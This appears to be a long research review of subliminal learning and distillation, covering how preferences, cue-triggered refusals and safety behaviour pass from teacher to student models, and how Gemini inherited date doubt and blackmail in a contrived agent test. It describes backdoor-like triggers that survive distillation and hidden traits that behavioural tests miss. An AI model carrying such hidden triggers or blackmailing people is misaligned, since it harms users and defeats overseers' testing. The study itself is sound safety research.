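$$\nabla L_{\text{trait}}(\theta_0)^\top \Delta\theta = -\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\,\lVert J d \rVert^2,$$

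which is zero or negative. The student gets better at the trait, or at least no worse, without training on any example of it.

A student can copy only part of the teacher's change, as an example with two weights shows. Suppose the model's outputs on the training inputs depend only on the sum of the weights, and the teacher's training raised the first weight by 1 and left the second alone. To match the teacher's outputs, the student's sum must rise by 1, and gradient descent does this by raising each weight by 0.5. The student therefore copies half of the teacher's change to the first weight and also changes the second, which the teacher's training did not. If the outputs depended only on the second weight, the student's weights would not change.

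The shared start matters because it gives $J$ and $d$ the same reference point. If the student starts from other weights, the gap between its outputs and the teacher's reflects every difference between the two networks. A weight in one network may also serve a different function from the weight in the same position in the other, so the sign of the product is no longer guaranteed.

### Training over many steps

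The guarantee covers only the first step, but real training takes thousands, and the student's Jacobian changes as it trains. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows that the non-negative form also breaks down once the teacher has taken several steps on different examples, though it argues that part of the form persists.

Kitkana and Arora compared two gradients throughout the student's training on noise, one for matching the spare outputs and one for classifying digits. The gradients were aligned on 78% of steps, but only weakly, with an average cosine of 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. When the researchers removed the aligned part of each step, accuracy on digits fell from 55% to 10%, while the student matched the spare outputs as well as before. A very weak alignment can therefore have a large effect if it persists through training.

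Transfer can also weaken when the teacher moves too far from the starting weights it shares with the student. In Zhang and Chen's digit experiments, the student's accuracy first rose as the teacher moved further from those weights, then fell. They attribute the fall to the linear approximation failing, since many different weight changes can then produce similar outputs.

Even a large change to a teacher model passes on little if it barely affects the outputs that the student trains on. Zhang and Chen trained small networks to classify both digits and clothing, then taught a copy to confuse trousers with sandals. They trained a student, which started from the original network, to match the copy's outputs on digits alone. With a narrow network of the simplest kind, the student confused the two at 41% of the teacher's rate. Wider networks of the same kind passed on less. Two convolutional networks,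 which process an image in patches, passed on almost nothing, while a simulated quantum network passed on 95%. No one knows how much of a disposition such as kindness affects the way a language model handles numbers or code, and it can't be estimated from the theorem.

### Which tokens carry the trait, and what the student learns

A list of numbers from a teacher model that prefers owls looks much like any other. To find out which parts of such lists transmit the bias, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, compared the numbers that teachers with different biases would generate. The numbers matched at most positions and diverged at about 5% to 18% of them. Students trained only on these divergence tokens still acquired the bias, while students trained only on the other tokens acquired little or none of it.

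*The Balloon Effect* (2026) repeats the test with a small Qwen3 model and two teachers, one for ravens and one for snails. The teachers diverged on 12% of tokens. Training on only those tokens produced 1.17 times the usual transfer, while training without them produced 0.14 times the usual amount. The other tokens therefore seem to add mostly noise.

Schrodi and colleagues found transfer even without the numbers that an earlier explanation depended on. In that explanation, particular numbers had become entangled with particular animals, so that making "087" more likely also made "owl" more likely. Nief and colleagues found that a liking for cats transferred best when the teacher always wrote its single most probable token. This is evidence against another explanation, that a large enough sample gradually reveals the teacher's full probabilities, because always choosing the most probable token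 involves no random sampling.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) investigates what the student learns. As a model reads text, it computes lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list that shifts the model's behaviour when added to the activations. Blank and colleagues found that the instruction to love an animal acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and that fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers gives the student a closely aligned vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. Removing the corresponding change from a trained student eliminated more than half of its new preference.

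This account predicts which traits will fail to transfer. Across 16 animals, the more readily a vector made the original Qwen model name an animal, the more often students acquired that preference (correlation 0.75). The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on the model's answers, and none of those preferences transferred. The account also suggests why the effect depends on the model. A vector that makes a network favour owls also slightly changes which numbers it chooses, in a way specific to that network. Steering an OLMo model towards a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers that a Qwen model with the same trait had written.

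The two accounts are compatible, since one locates the signal in the data and the other describes what the student learns from it, but neither is complete. In *The Balloon Effect*, the parts of the network that encode the trait in the numbers accounted for only about half of what the student learned.

### The dispute over low-rank fine-tuning

Most of these students were fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The rank of the matrices limits how many independent directions the update can use. Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is a side effect of this limit. In their test of a preference for wolves, students named wolves 21% of the time at rank 8, 50% at rank 32, 22% at rank 256 and 10% at rank 512, compared with about 9% for the original model. When the researchers fine-tuned all the weights, the effect disappeared.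 Blank and colleagues also found no effect with full fine-tuning.

Other researchers have since produced subliminal learning at every LoRA rank they tried and under full fine-tuning, so it may also matter to developers who train all of a model's weights. Tuning the learning rate separately for each rank was enough to restore transfer at low ranks. At rank 256 and with full fine-tuning, 10,000 examples produced no transfer at any learning rate. With 250,000 examples, models trained at every LoRA rank acquired the trait, and full fine-tuning approached the same level as the data grew to a million examples. Repeating the same 10,000 examples 40 times worked less well than training twice on 25,800 different ones. This is consistent with the divergence-token explanation, because repetition adds no new divergence tokens.

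The reply seems convincing on the narrow point, and large developers certainly have enough data. One of the runs also showed that a trait can be present before it appears in a model's outputs. For the first thousand steps, the student almost never named cats, but the probability it gave to the word rose smoothly. The sampling method discarded improbable tokens, so the preference stayed hidden until that probability crossed the cutoff.

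Nief and colleagues' other main finding, that students show the trait mainly under the prompt used in training, still stands. They trained students with a system prompt (the standing instruction at the top of a conversation) that called the model ChatGPT. At rank 8, these students named wolves 98% of the time under the same prompt and 1% of the time under Qwen's usual one. Schrodi and colleagues found that rewording the prompts, or mixing in data from a second model with the same bias, also mostly stopped the effect. Commercial training mixes many sources and many kinds of prompt, so the rates in these experiments are probably higher than they would be in practice.

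### Paraphrases, other model families and judges' scores

Ordinary prose, like numbers, can carry a trait. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told copies of GPT-4.1 nano to love an animal, then gave them sentences to paraphrase. Another model discarded any paraphrase that altered the meaning. When the sentences were unrelated to animals, students trained on a dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases named dolphins 19 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher did. Students of an eagle-loving teacher named eagles 11 points more often. The gain was two or three points for elephants and wolves, and was not statistically significant for owls.

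The researchers then supplied sentences that insulted the animal, such as a claim that dolphins are vicious bullies. The paraphrases kept the insults, and the students still came to prefer dolphins by 18 points and eagles by 13. Paraphrases of the same insults by a neutral teacher had no clear effect. The wording carried a preference that the content contradicted, so a successor might also learn kindness from brisk text. But the teacher's instruction kept the preference active while it wrote, and a dormant disposition may not affect a model's wording in this way.

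Transfer between different models is usually weaker, as Tang and colleagues found. Other researchers got clearer results across model families by having the teacher, Google's Gemma 3 12B, answer open-ended questions in a few words while trying to express a love of Catholicism, the United Kingdom, New York, Stalin or Ronald Reagan. They then removed every answer that keyword filters or a strict judge model could connect with the subject. Students from the Qwen and OLMo families still acquired the preferences, though sometimes for a related subject instead. For example, a student of the Stalin-loving teacher might prefer Lenin.

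The answers kept faint associations, such as the Catholic teacher's answer of gold for the colour of joy, so this is not quite subliminal learning. Different models learn such associations from similar human text, but they are unlikely to share arbitrary links between numbers and animals. Vo and colleagues report a similar conjecture as one explanation of why numbers rarely transmit traits between different models. Kindness has many associations in human writing, so it may pass between models more easily this way than a liking for owls. Any student can copy habits that are plainly visible in a text, even without these associations.

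A trait can even pass through scores. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), a biased judge compared lists of numbers written by a neutral student, which then trained on the judge's preferences. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to a standard form of reinforcement learning. Their student wrote lists of numbers or invented syllables in groups of eight. A judge, made from the student's own base model and given a favourite animal, rewarded each list according to the probability it assigned to that list.

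The researchers tried 48 combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals, and excluded two because the lists were unusable. In 17 of the remaining 46, the student's preference shifted measurably towards the judge's favourite, compared with a student whose judge preferred another animal. When the researchers removed only the difference between the two judges' scores, the transfer stopped. They detected no transfer with judges from another model family. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%, and the students' choices often stayed the same. In the same design, however, judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers affected how students answered.

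A grader can thus pass on a disposition without ever scoring a kind answer, which makes grading a less restricted route between generations than it seemed. This can happen only if the disposition affects how the grader ranks the student's text. Kim and Choi found that judges that had acquired the same preference from different data favoured different strings, and that their rankings did not reliably change the student.

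### Topic and attitude

Most experiments use teacher models that love something, which makes it hard to tell whether the student model inherits the love or only a focus on its subject. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) therefore trained students on numbers from teachers instructed to hate something. The table shows how often students named the hated thing as a favourite.

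| Subject | Teacher loves it | Teacher hates it |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 42% | 39% |
| Owls | 9% | 0% |
| Crimson | 65% | 3% |

Because the original model already named a cat as an animal it loved 8% of the time, a teacher that hated cats made its students like them. When asked which animal they hated, two of that teacher's three students almost never named a cat, and the third named one 60% of the time. The students' answers did show the aversion to owls and crimson, but the students still gave both words a higher probability than the original model did. The researchers conclude that teachers pass on the subject more reliably than their attitude toward it.

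Kim and Choi's judges behaved similarly. Changing the instruction from loving an animal to hating it left most of a judge's preferences among numbers unchanged, and those preferences came mainly from the presence of the animal's name in the prompt. Kim and Choi tested different instructions in six cases, and love transferred in five, hatred in three and a neutral mention in two.

The trait can also shift to a related one during transmission. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how training on one teacher's outputs changed the probability of 30 related answers. In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more probability than the teacher's own trait. For instance, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. A disposition such as concern for the weak might similarly become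 general warmth, or just a tendency to mention weakness.

These results don't contradict the theorem. The student's step has a non-negative product with the teacher's whole change $d$, and an instruction to hate cats changes the teacher in at least two ways. It makes cats more prominent and creates a negative attitude towards them. If the numbers reflect the first change more strongly than the second, the student can move towards its teacher overall while acquiring the opposite attitude.

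### Ten generations of numbers

In this group, only Vo and colleagues followed a trait through a long succession of models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls, then repeated the number experiment for ten generations, with each student writing 30,000 number lists to train the next. They ran three such successions and asked each model in 20 different ways to choose an animal.

The first teachers always named owls. Their students did so 56% of the time and the tenth generation 21%, while the original model never did in 300 answers. The researchers also measured how far each model's activations had moved from the original's in the direction of an owl-loving teacher. The tenth generation kept 57% of the first teacher's shift. The decline slowed, and if the trend continued, about 45% would remain after a hundred generations. These figures may overstate how well the trait persists,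 because the researchers chose two of the three teachers for producing unusually large amounts of usable data.

When Vo and colleagues removed the usual system prompt, none of the tenth-generation models named an owl in 180 answers, but the internal shift was still present for every question. When they added one of these models' shifts to the original model's activations, again without the system prompt, the original model named owls in 19% of answers. The trait had thus passed through ten generations of numbers and persisted in a setting where no behavioural test detected it.

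The preference for owls became dormant because the setting changed, and no one had trained it away. More importantly, each model wrote its numbers under the usual prompt, where the preference was active. Vo and colleagues leave open whether a model that shows no sign of a trait could still pass it on.

Examining a model's weights may be another way to detect a trait that does not show in its outputs. Amjith and colleagues compared the changes fine-tuning made to each student's weights with the model's internal representations of 12,688 English words. The exact name of the trait was the best match for 24 of 30 students and ranked in the top ten for the rest. The method worked even for colours, which had no visible effect when the researchers used the students to guide an image generator.

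### When the teacher has suppressed the trait

No published study appears to have tested subliminal learning from a teacher whose trait had been trained away. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) lists the ways researchers have given teachers their traits: prompting, fine-tuning, steering, and using a prompted teacher to select existing data. All of these add a trait rather than remove one. What follows is inferred from the theorem and has the same limits.

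Suppose a base model has learned kindness from human text, and its weights are the shared start $\theta_0$. Developers train one copy to be brisk, which changes its weights by $s$. They then train a second copy of the base model on the brisk copy's outputs. The teacher's difference from the shared start is $d = s$, so the student's first step is

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, J^\top J s.$$

Kindness does not appear in this expression. It was in the starting weights of both models, so the student keeps it without having to learn it from the teacher. The teacher's outputs transmit the suppression. Subliminal learning therefore makes the students brisker in this case, contrary to the hope that it would pass on the teacher's hidden kindness.

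The student would probably copy the suppression only partly. If it trained only on code, it would acquire only as much briskness as the teacher's code reflected, and might be kinder in conversation than its teacher. Suppose each generation restarted from $\theta_0$ and learned from the one before, copying 90% of its suppression. About 35% would remain after ten generations, and the original kindness would gradually show again unless developers suppressed it afresh. The preference for owls that Vo and colleagues studied faded in much the same way.

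The calculation changes if the teacher acquired its kindness after leaving the shared start. Suppose that later training added kindness, changing the weights by $k$, and that suppression then changed them by $s$. The student now moves along $J^\top J(k+s)$. Whether this takes it towards kindness depends on the sign of

$$k^\top J^\top J (k+s) = \lVert Jk \rVert^2 + (Jk)^\top (Js).$$

The first term measures the trace that kindness leaves in the outputs, and it is never negative. The second depends on how suppression alters the same outputs. In conversations where suppression hides the kindness completely, $Js$ cancels $Jk$ and the total is zero. In code or lists of numbers, suppression may have little effect while kindness still leaves slight traces, in which case the total is positive. A kindness that developers added late and trained away only in conversation could, in principle, pass to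 a student through unrelated text. The kindness would not pass if the suppression removed every trace of it, or reversed the earlier training so that $s = -k$.

Human-derived kindness mostly belongs to the first case, as long as each new assistant starts from the same base model. If developers pretrain a new base model for each generation, the assistants do not share a starting point, so the theorem does not apply to the kindness or its suppression.

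The experiments with hated animals give reason to doubt the first prediction. If the subject of a trait is transmitted more reliably than the attitude toward it, a teacher trained to avoid kindness might make kindness more prominent in its students. But those teachers had instructions that kept the hated animal relevant throughout, whereas training for efficiency might make a model stop representing other people's feelings as relevant. Amjith and colleagues note that their students trained on sampled text, and that training students to match the teacher's full probabilities might transmit the attitude too.

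A relearning test alone cannot show whether a student's kindness came from its teacher or from its own base model. To find out, researchers would have to compare the student with a second student built from the same base model and trained on similar text from a teacher whose kindness had not been suppressed.

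## Trigger-dependent behaviour under four kinds of distillation

Kindness is hard to trace from teacher to student because most students have already learned some of it from human text. An arbitrary habit is easier to trace. If a teacher refuses any request that contains a particular cue, and its student starts doing the same, the student must have learned it during distillation. Such a habit also does not appear in the teacher's ordinary outputs, which makes it the closest laboratory stand-in for a dormant disposition. The match is imperfect because the cue brings out the behaviour at full strength, and a suppressed disposition may have no such cue.

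Mansurov and colleagues planted this kind of habit in two teachers, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-4B. They fine-tuned each on about 1,000 instructions. Half contained a cue and were paired with a fixed refusal sentence, while the rest had no cue and were paired with ordinary answers. They repeated this with four different cues. The teachers refused at least 98.5% of requests with the cue and at most 5.5% of requests without it.

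The researchers trained two sizes of student from each teacher, either a fresh copy of the teacher's original model or a smaller model from the same family. They used 3,000 prompts that asked for either the continuation of a list of numbers or answers to general questions. They did not add the cue to any prompt. For each kind of prompt, some students trained on the teacher's sampled text and others learned to match its probabilities for the 1,000 likeliest tokens at each position. The table shows how often the students refused requests containing the cue that transferred best.

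| Student | Before distillation | Text, numbers | Text, answers | Probabilities, numbers | Probabilities, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% | 0.5% | 3% | 9% | 69% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.5% | 19% |
| Gemma-4B | 1.5% | 2% | 1.5% | 2% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 1.5% | 2% | 0% | 2.5% | 56.5% |
| Average | 0.75% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 5% | 57.5% |

Students trained on sampled text refused about as rarely as they had before distillation, while those trained to match the teacher's probabilities on ordinary answers refused more than half the time on average. Gemma-2B also refused this often, even though it started from different weights than its teacher, so transfer through matched probabilities does not depend on the shared initialisation that matters so much in subliminal learning.

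The average of 57.5% is a favourable case because it was measured with a cue whose design other researchers had developed to survive distillation. With the other three cues, the same students averaged 22%. Most of the figures also come from a single training run. The results for sampled text are more consistent, staying near the starting level with every cue and every student.

The students' refusals also differed from the teacher's. None of them produced the planted sentence. They apologised in their own words or said they did not understand the question, and a judge model counted these answers as refusals. In 14 of 60 refusals by Qwen3-1.7B students, the student objected that the cue itself made the request invalid. The students may therefore have learned either to refuse in response to that cue or to refuse odd-looking requests more readily in general. Mansurov and colleagues did not try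 other odd strings, so their results do not show which explanation is correct.

### Why probabilities can carry what samples miss

The Gemma teachers gave the refusal sentence an average log-probability of −0.49 per token on requests without a cue. The sentence is roughly 20 tokens long, so its total probability on a typical request was around $e^{-9.8}$, or one in 18,000. That is rare enough for the sentence not to appear in 3,000 sampled answers, though the teacher's probabilities would still reflect it.

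This alone would teach the student only a faint general readiness to refuse. To learn when to refuse, it also needs information about how that readiness changes with the request. Suppose $x$ measures how closely a request resembles one with the cue, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for the cue itself, and the teacher refuses with probability

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+wx)}}, \qquad b=-10,\quad w=14.$$

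At $x=0$ the teacher refuses about once in 22,000 requests, and at $x=0.1$ about once in 5,400. A student given both exact probabilities can recover $b$ and $w$, which give $p(1)$ as 98%, although the student has never encountered the cue or a refusal. A few thousand sampled answers would probably show no difference between the two kinds of request. If every training request had $x=0$, even exact probabilities would determine only $b$, and the student would learn nothing about the cue.

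Real networks don't follow such a simple formula, so a student's predictions for unfamiliar requests will be less accurate. But the same effect occurs in small networks. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) trained a teacher to memorise random labels for a set of points, so knowing some labels didn't help predict the others. They trained students on 60% of the points and tested them on the rest. Students trained only on the labels got about 30% right, close to chance with three options. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities got about 50% right.

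In a second task, small transformers learned to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 113. Some teachers had memorised their examples without finding the general rule. Students trained on enough of such a teacher's probabilities could reproduce all of its memorised answers, including those held out of their own training, but they also inherited its failure on other sums. Students whose training targets were closer to plain labels sometimes found the rule that the teacher had missed. Matching probabilities therefore passed on more of the teacher's limitations as well as more of its hidden knowledge. Similarly, a student of a brisk teacher might keep more of its own kindness if it trained only on the teacher's text and not on its probabilities.

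Text can reveal small differences in probability too, but only in large amounts. If a behaviour has probability $p$, its frequency in $n$ independent samples has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

It takes about 40,000 samples to distinguish a rate of 1.1% from one of 1.0% by two standard errors. The teacher's probabilities show the difference immediately.

*Beyond Owls* reports transfer through sampled text at a much larger scale. A teacher trained to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a certain kind of name wrote only lists of numbers. Students that matched its probabilities on 90,000 lists answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with such names and never on other prompts, so they had learned the condition as well as the behaviour. A student trained on the text of 4.5 million sampled lists first answered in French after about 3.4 million training examples, reached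 17%, and ended at 8.5%.

These figures do not precisely measure the advantage of probabilities, because the two experiments gave their teachers the habit in different ways. Transfer also depended on the set-up. The rate never exceeded 1% when the researchers trained added weights of the same rank throughout the network instead of only in its attention layers. Still, the set of 4.5 million lists was 1,500 times as large as the sets Mansurov and colleagues used. Their near-zero results show that a modest amount of sampled text did not pass on the refusals, but they do not show that the text contained no trace of them.

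Their own measurements suggest that distillation may have changed the student in ways its answers did not show. On requests with a cue, the average probability per token that Qwen3-1.7B gave to the planted sentence rose from 0.7% before distillation to 11% after training on the teacher's sampled answers, and to 35% when the student matched the teacher's probabilities. But the researchers did not report the same measure for these students on uncued requests, or for students of an ordinary teacher. Training on any assistant's answers might have made an apology like the planted sentence more likely.

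### A broad property in the same experiment

A property that affects most of a teacher's outputs should be easier to pass on through text. To test this, Mansurov and colleagues fine-tuned other teachers on multiple-choice science questions, then trained students by the same four methods on data that contained none of the questions. The tests were GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The teacher had trained on the GPQA test questions themselves, but for ARC-Challenge it had trained on questions that were not in the test.

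All four students scored higher on GPQA after training on sampled text. The average gain was 3.2 percentage points from lists of numbers and 4.8 from ordinary answers. Training them to match the teacher's probabilities gave no further improvement. The researchers conclude that students learn the teacher's benchmark knowledge from sampled text but not its trigger-dependent refusal.

Some of this gain did not come from the teacher's extra training. For their smallest student, Qwen3-0.6B, the researchers repeated the distillation with a teacher that had not trained on the benchmark. The table gives the student's accuracy after training on sampled text.

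| Test and training text | Before distillation | Ordinary teacher | Benchmark-trained teacher | Difference between teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, numbers | 26.3% | 28.3% | 29.8% | 1.5 points |
| GPQA, answers | 26.3% | 26.3% | 31.3% | 5.1 points |
| ARC-Challenge, numbers | 50.0% | 47.4% | 56.3% | 8.9 points |
| ARC-Challenge, answers | 50.0% | 49.2% | 57.3% | 8.0 points |

On GPQA, more than half of the gain from numbers also appeared with the ordinary teacher. The remaining 1.5 points are three of the test's 198 questions, and random guessing would score 25%. This result is too weak to show that knowledge of GPQA passed through numbers. The evidence from ARC-Challenge is much stronger, because the test is longer and the gap between the two teachers is about a hundred questions.

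Even there, the effect may be limited to one model family. Gemma-2B gained less than 0.4 points on ARC-Challenge from sampled text, although its teacher scored almost 11 points higher. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that Gemma models had little room to improve, but this explanation fits Gemma-4B, which already scored 89%, better than Gemma-2B, which scored 78%. The Qwen student also may not have acquired scientific knowledge. Its teacher had learned to answer with a single letter, and the student might instead have learned a better way to handle multiple-choice questions.

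The distinction between broad and conditional properties is still useful. A broad property can shift the teacher's choices at many positions in a text, so even unrelated samples contain many small signs of it. This agrees with Blank and colleagues' finding that traits passing through unrelated data act much like one constant shift in a model's activations. A conditional habit may leave the outputs almost unchanged when the cue is absent. But a constant shift can also produce conditional behaviour, as it did for the teacher in the sampled-text experiment in *Beyond Owls*. The effect on a student depends on how much the property changes the outputs it trains on, which is hard to tell from a description of the behaviour.

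Open kindness is a broad property in this sense, and the chains of fine-tuned models suggest that ordinary text can pass it on. Kindness that survives suppression only in unusual circumstances is more like the planted refusal. Whether it gets passed on would depend on whether the training prompts include those circumstances, or on whether the developers use the teacher's probabilities.

### When the training prompts contain the cue

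Distillation prompts will sometimes contain a natural cue, such as a user's mention of an illness. To study this case, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, planted a refusal triggered by such a cue in Qwen, Llama and Gemma teachers with three or four billion parameters. They distilled these teachers into students with 0.5 to one billion parameters, training the students on both the teacher's answers and its probabilities. The cue appeared in 150 of the 3,000 distillation prompts.

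The researchers also tested six other strings of the same length, to find out whether the models had learned the cue or just refused anything unusual. If $A$ is the share of requests a model refuses when they contain the cue, and $C_j$ the share when they contain the $j$th other string, its selectivity is

$$S = A - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{j=1}^{6} C_j.$$

Selectivity is near 1 for a model that refuses only on the cue and 0 for one that refuses equally often on every string. The cue's position in the request was fixed in half the experiments and varied in the rest. The table gives average refusal rates.

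| Family and position of cue | Teacher, cue | Teacher, other strings | Student, cue | Student, other strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, fixed | 99.5% | 99.0% | 95.0% | 43.7% |
| Qwen, varied | 96.3% | 51.4% | 16.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama, fixed | 100% | 70.6% | 96.9% | 5.8% |
| Llama, varied | 99.5% | 38.3% | 47.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemma, fixed | 99.7% | 13.1% | 97.4% | 16.9% |
| Gemma, varied | 99.9% | 14.1% | 79.2% | 25.5% |

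The students' boundary between refusing and answering differed from their teachers'. With a fixed position, the Llama teachers refused most requests that contained the wrong string, while their students refused hardly any. With a varied position, the Gemma students refused less often on the cue than their teachers did, but more often on other strings. A test that used only the cue would have missed these differences.

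To measure how much the teachers contributed, Sumit and colleagues trained other students on the same prompts without a teacher. These students learned from human-written answers to the 2,850 ordinary prompts and from the refusal sentence on the 150 prompts with the cue. When the cue's position was fixed, the Llama and Gemma students learned the habit almost as well as the distilled ones. They refused 87% to 93% of requests with the cue, and their selectivity was 0.89 and 0.77, compared with 0.91 and 0.81 after distillation. The distilled Llama and Gemma students could therefore have learned nearly all of the habit from the 150 examples.

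The Qwen student, the smallest of the three, did need its teacher. Trained without one, it refused only about 10% of requests containing the cue. Trained on the teacher's text but not its probabilities, it refused 62%. The examples containing the cue had the same answers in both cases, so the improvement must have come from replacing human answers to ordinary prompts with the teacher's. Sumit and colleagues suggest that the teacher's style was easier for the student to fit, which left it more capacity for learning the unusual examples. If so, ordinary text from a teacher can help a student learn a hidden behaviour even if the text carries no information about that behaviour.

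The training data also determined where in a request the cue worked. Gemma teachers trained with the cue in a fixed position still refused 44% to 89% of requests when the cue appeared elsewhere. Their students refused only 10% to 14% of these requests, about the same as students with no teacher. The teachers had generalised beyond their training, but their students learned the narrower behaviour shown in the examples.

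In the Qwen experiments with a fixed cue, students trained on 60 examples refused 7% of requests with the cue, while those trained on 150 refused 95%. For kindness, this suggests that a few conversations could matter more than the teacher's full range of hidden behaviour. If an otherwise brisk teacher still consoles users who mention a death, a modest number of those conversations might teach its student to do the same. The student might not console users who have lost a job, even if the teacher would.

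The same can happen when the student generates the training text. Song and Zheng describe an experiment in which a clean student trained on-policy with a compromised teacher, using prompts that included the teacher's cue. The student learned to behave harmfully when the cue was present, but it refused harmful requests without the cue more often. A safety test that didn't include the cue would have shown only the improvement.

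### Students that never met the cue

Sumit and colleagues also trained students on prompts that never contained the cue. These students' selectivity was within 0.004 of zero in every family and for both kinds of position. They had access to their teacher's probabilities, so the result seems to contradict the high refusal rates that Mansurov and colleagues found.

Much of the conflict may come from how the two groups counted refusals. Sumit and colleagues counted an answer only if it began with the exact planted sentence. By a similar measure, every student in the study by Mansurov and colleagues would have scored 0%, including the one that refused 85.5% of requests in its own words. The two groups also used different cues. When Mansurov and colleagues used a single rare word, which is closer to the cue in the other study, their smaller students refused 11% and 17% of requests after learning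 to match the teacher's probabilities on ordinary answers. Sumit and colleagues could have missed effects of that size if their students paraphrased the planted sentence.

Only one of the studies recognised paraphrases, and only the other tested other strings. It is therefore well established that students given no examples of the cue did not reproduce the planted sentence, but it remains uncertain whether their looser refusals depended on the particular cue.

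### How far a planted refusal resembles kindness

The planted habit was one sentence, linked to one cue by a few hundred examples. A model that learns kindness from human writing encounters it in many situations and wordings. Grief resembles illness, loneliness and disappointment, so many ordinary prompts would lie partway between a neutral request and one that calls for comfort. In the formula above, $x$ would be well above zero for these prompts. A teacher's probabilities might therefore reveal more about its remaining kindness than about its reaction to an arbitrary string.

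The way researchers plant habits could bias the comparison in the opposite direction. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with their originals. Even on the first few tokens of unrelated web text, the differences in activations revealed what the models had been fine-tuned on. Adding those differences to the activations made the models write text resembling their fine-tuning data. Mixing unrelated text into the training mostly removed the effect, and the researchers warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may be unrealistic substitutes for more broadly trained ones. A planted habit might leak into unrelated outputs more than a disposition acquired from varied text. Mansurov and colleagues trained their teacher models on equal numbers of ordinary and cued examples, which may have reduced the problem.

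*Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the case of a disposition learned in pretraining. The teacher, SafeLM-1.7B, had learned to avoid harmful behaviour from a pretraining corpus in which the model's developers had rewritten unsafe documents. The researchers distilled this behaviour into SmolLM2-1.7B, which had ordinary pretraining. They then fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

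| Model | Before mathematics training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-pretrained model | 0.16% | 0.80% |
| Student matched to it on text the student wrote | 0.16% | 5.16% |
| Student matched to it on text the teacher wrote | 0.31% | 15.47% |
| Ordinary model with standard safety training only | 2.58% | 14.16% |

The two students looked almost equally safe at first, but the one trained on the teacher's text lost far more of its safety during harmless further training than the one trained on its own text. It had also matched the teacher's probabilities, so matching them was not enough to make the behaviour last. The difference may be due to who wrote the training text. The direction of the KL divergence may also have contributed, because it was forward for the teacher's text and reverse for the student's.

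The teacher also needed to have learned the behaviour in pretraining. When Shang and colleagues used a teacher with only standard safety training, on-policy distillation produced a student whose harmful compliance rose from 1.78% to 15.82%. Even the better student was less robust than the safety-pretrained model. When at least a fifth of the later training data was harmful, that student did no better than a model with standard safety training, while the safety-pretrained model remained much safer.

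If the same is true of kindness, a successor could seem as kind as its predecessor but lose that kindness more easily when developers next train it to get results. The comparison is optimistic in one respect, because the safety-pretrained teacher openly showed its good behaviour on prompts chosen to bring it out, and a teacher with suppressed kindness would not.

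## Gemini's inherited habits and the failure of filtering

Researchers planted the refusals in those experiments, but commercial models also pick up habits that nobody intended. Developers who want to keep such a habit out of the next model often start by deleting the training answers that show it. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (June 2026), an informal study of Google's Gemini models by Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, examines why this works so poorly. SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning. For two of the three habits studied, deleting the most relevant prompts changed almost nothing, while keeping those prompts but using another model's answers removed the habit.

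### Three habits from fine-tuning

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* (2026) compares the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The two versions scored about the same on tests of misaligned choices, unsafe answers, needless refusals and cheating at programming tasks, so reinforcement learning had apparently done little to change these properties. The team does not extend the finding to other companies' models, and one commenter suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety might simply be ineffective. But if supervised fine-tuning sets most of a model's character, and an earlier model wrote the answers used for it, the earlier model's habits can pass directly to its successor.

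The later study measured three habits:

- Negative emotion: the researchers told the model again and again that it was wrong, and another model rated the distress in its replies from 0 to 10.
- Date doubt: the model refused to believe that the year was 2026. The test consisted of 800 requests to summarise documents dated 2026.
- Blackmail: in a highly contrived test, the model acted as an email agent at an invented company and could use evidence of an affair as leverage.

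### The same prompts with different teachers

For comparison, the team chose Olmo 3, an open model without the habits whose training data is public. They took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's fine-tuning data and assembled four sets of answers. The first was the set Olmo had trained on, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 (called Olmo's answers below). Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, each wrote one of the other three. The team then fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on each set separately. The student and the prompts stayed the same, so any difference between the resulting models had to come from the answers.

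Date doubt and blackmail both persisted in the student trained on Gemini's answers, but not in the one trained on Olmo's. With Kimi and GLM as teachers, the student's rates again tended to follow the teacher's, though students doubted the date less often than their teachers and blackmailed more often. Google DeepMind takes this as evidence that students don't simply copy whatever traits the teacher has.

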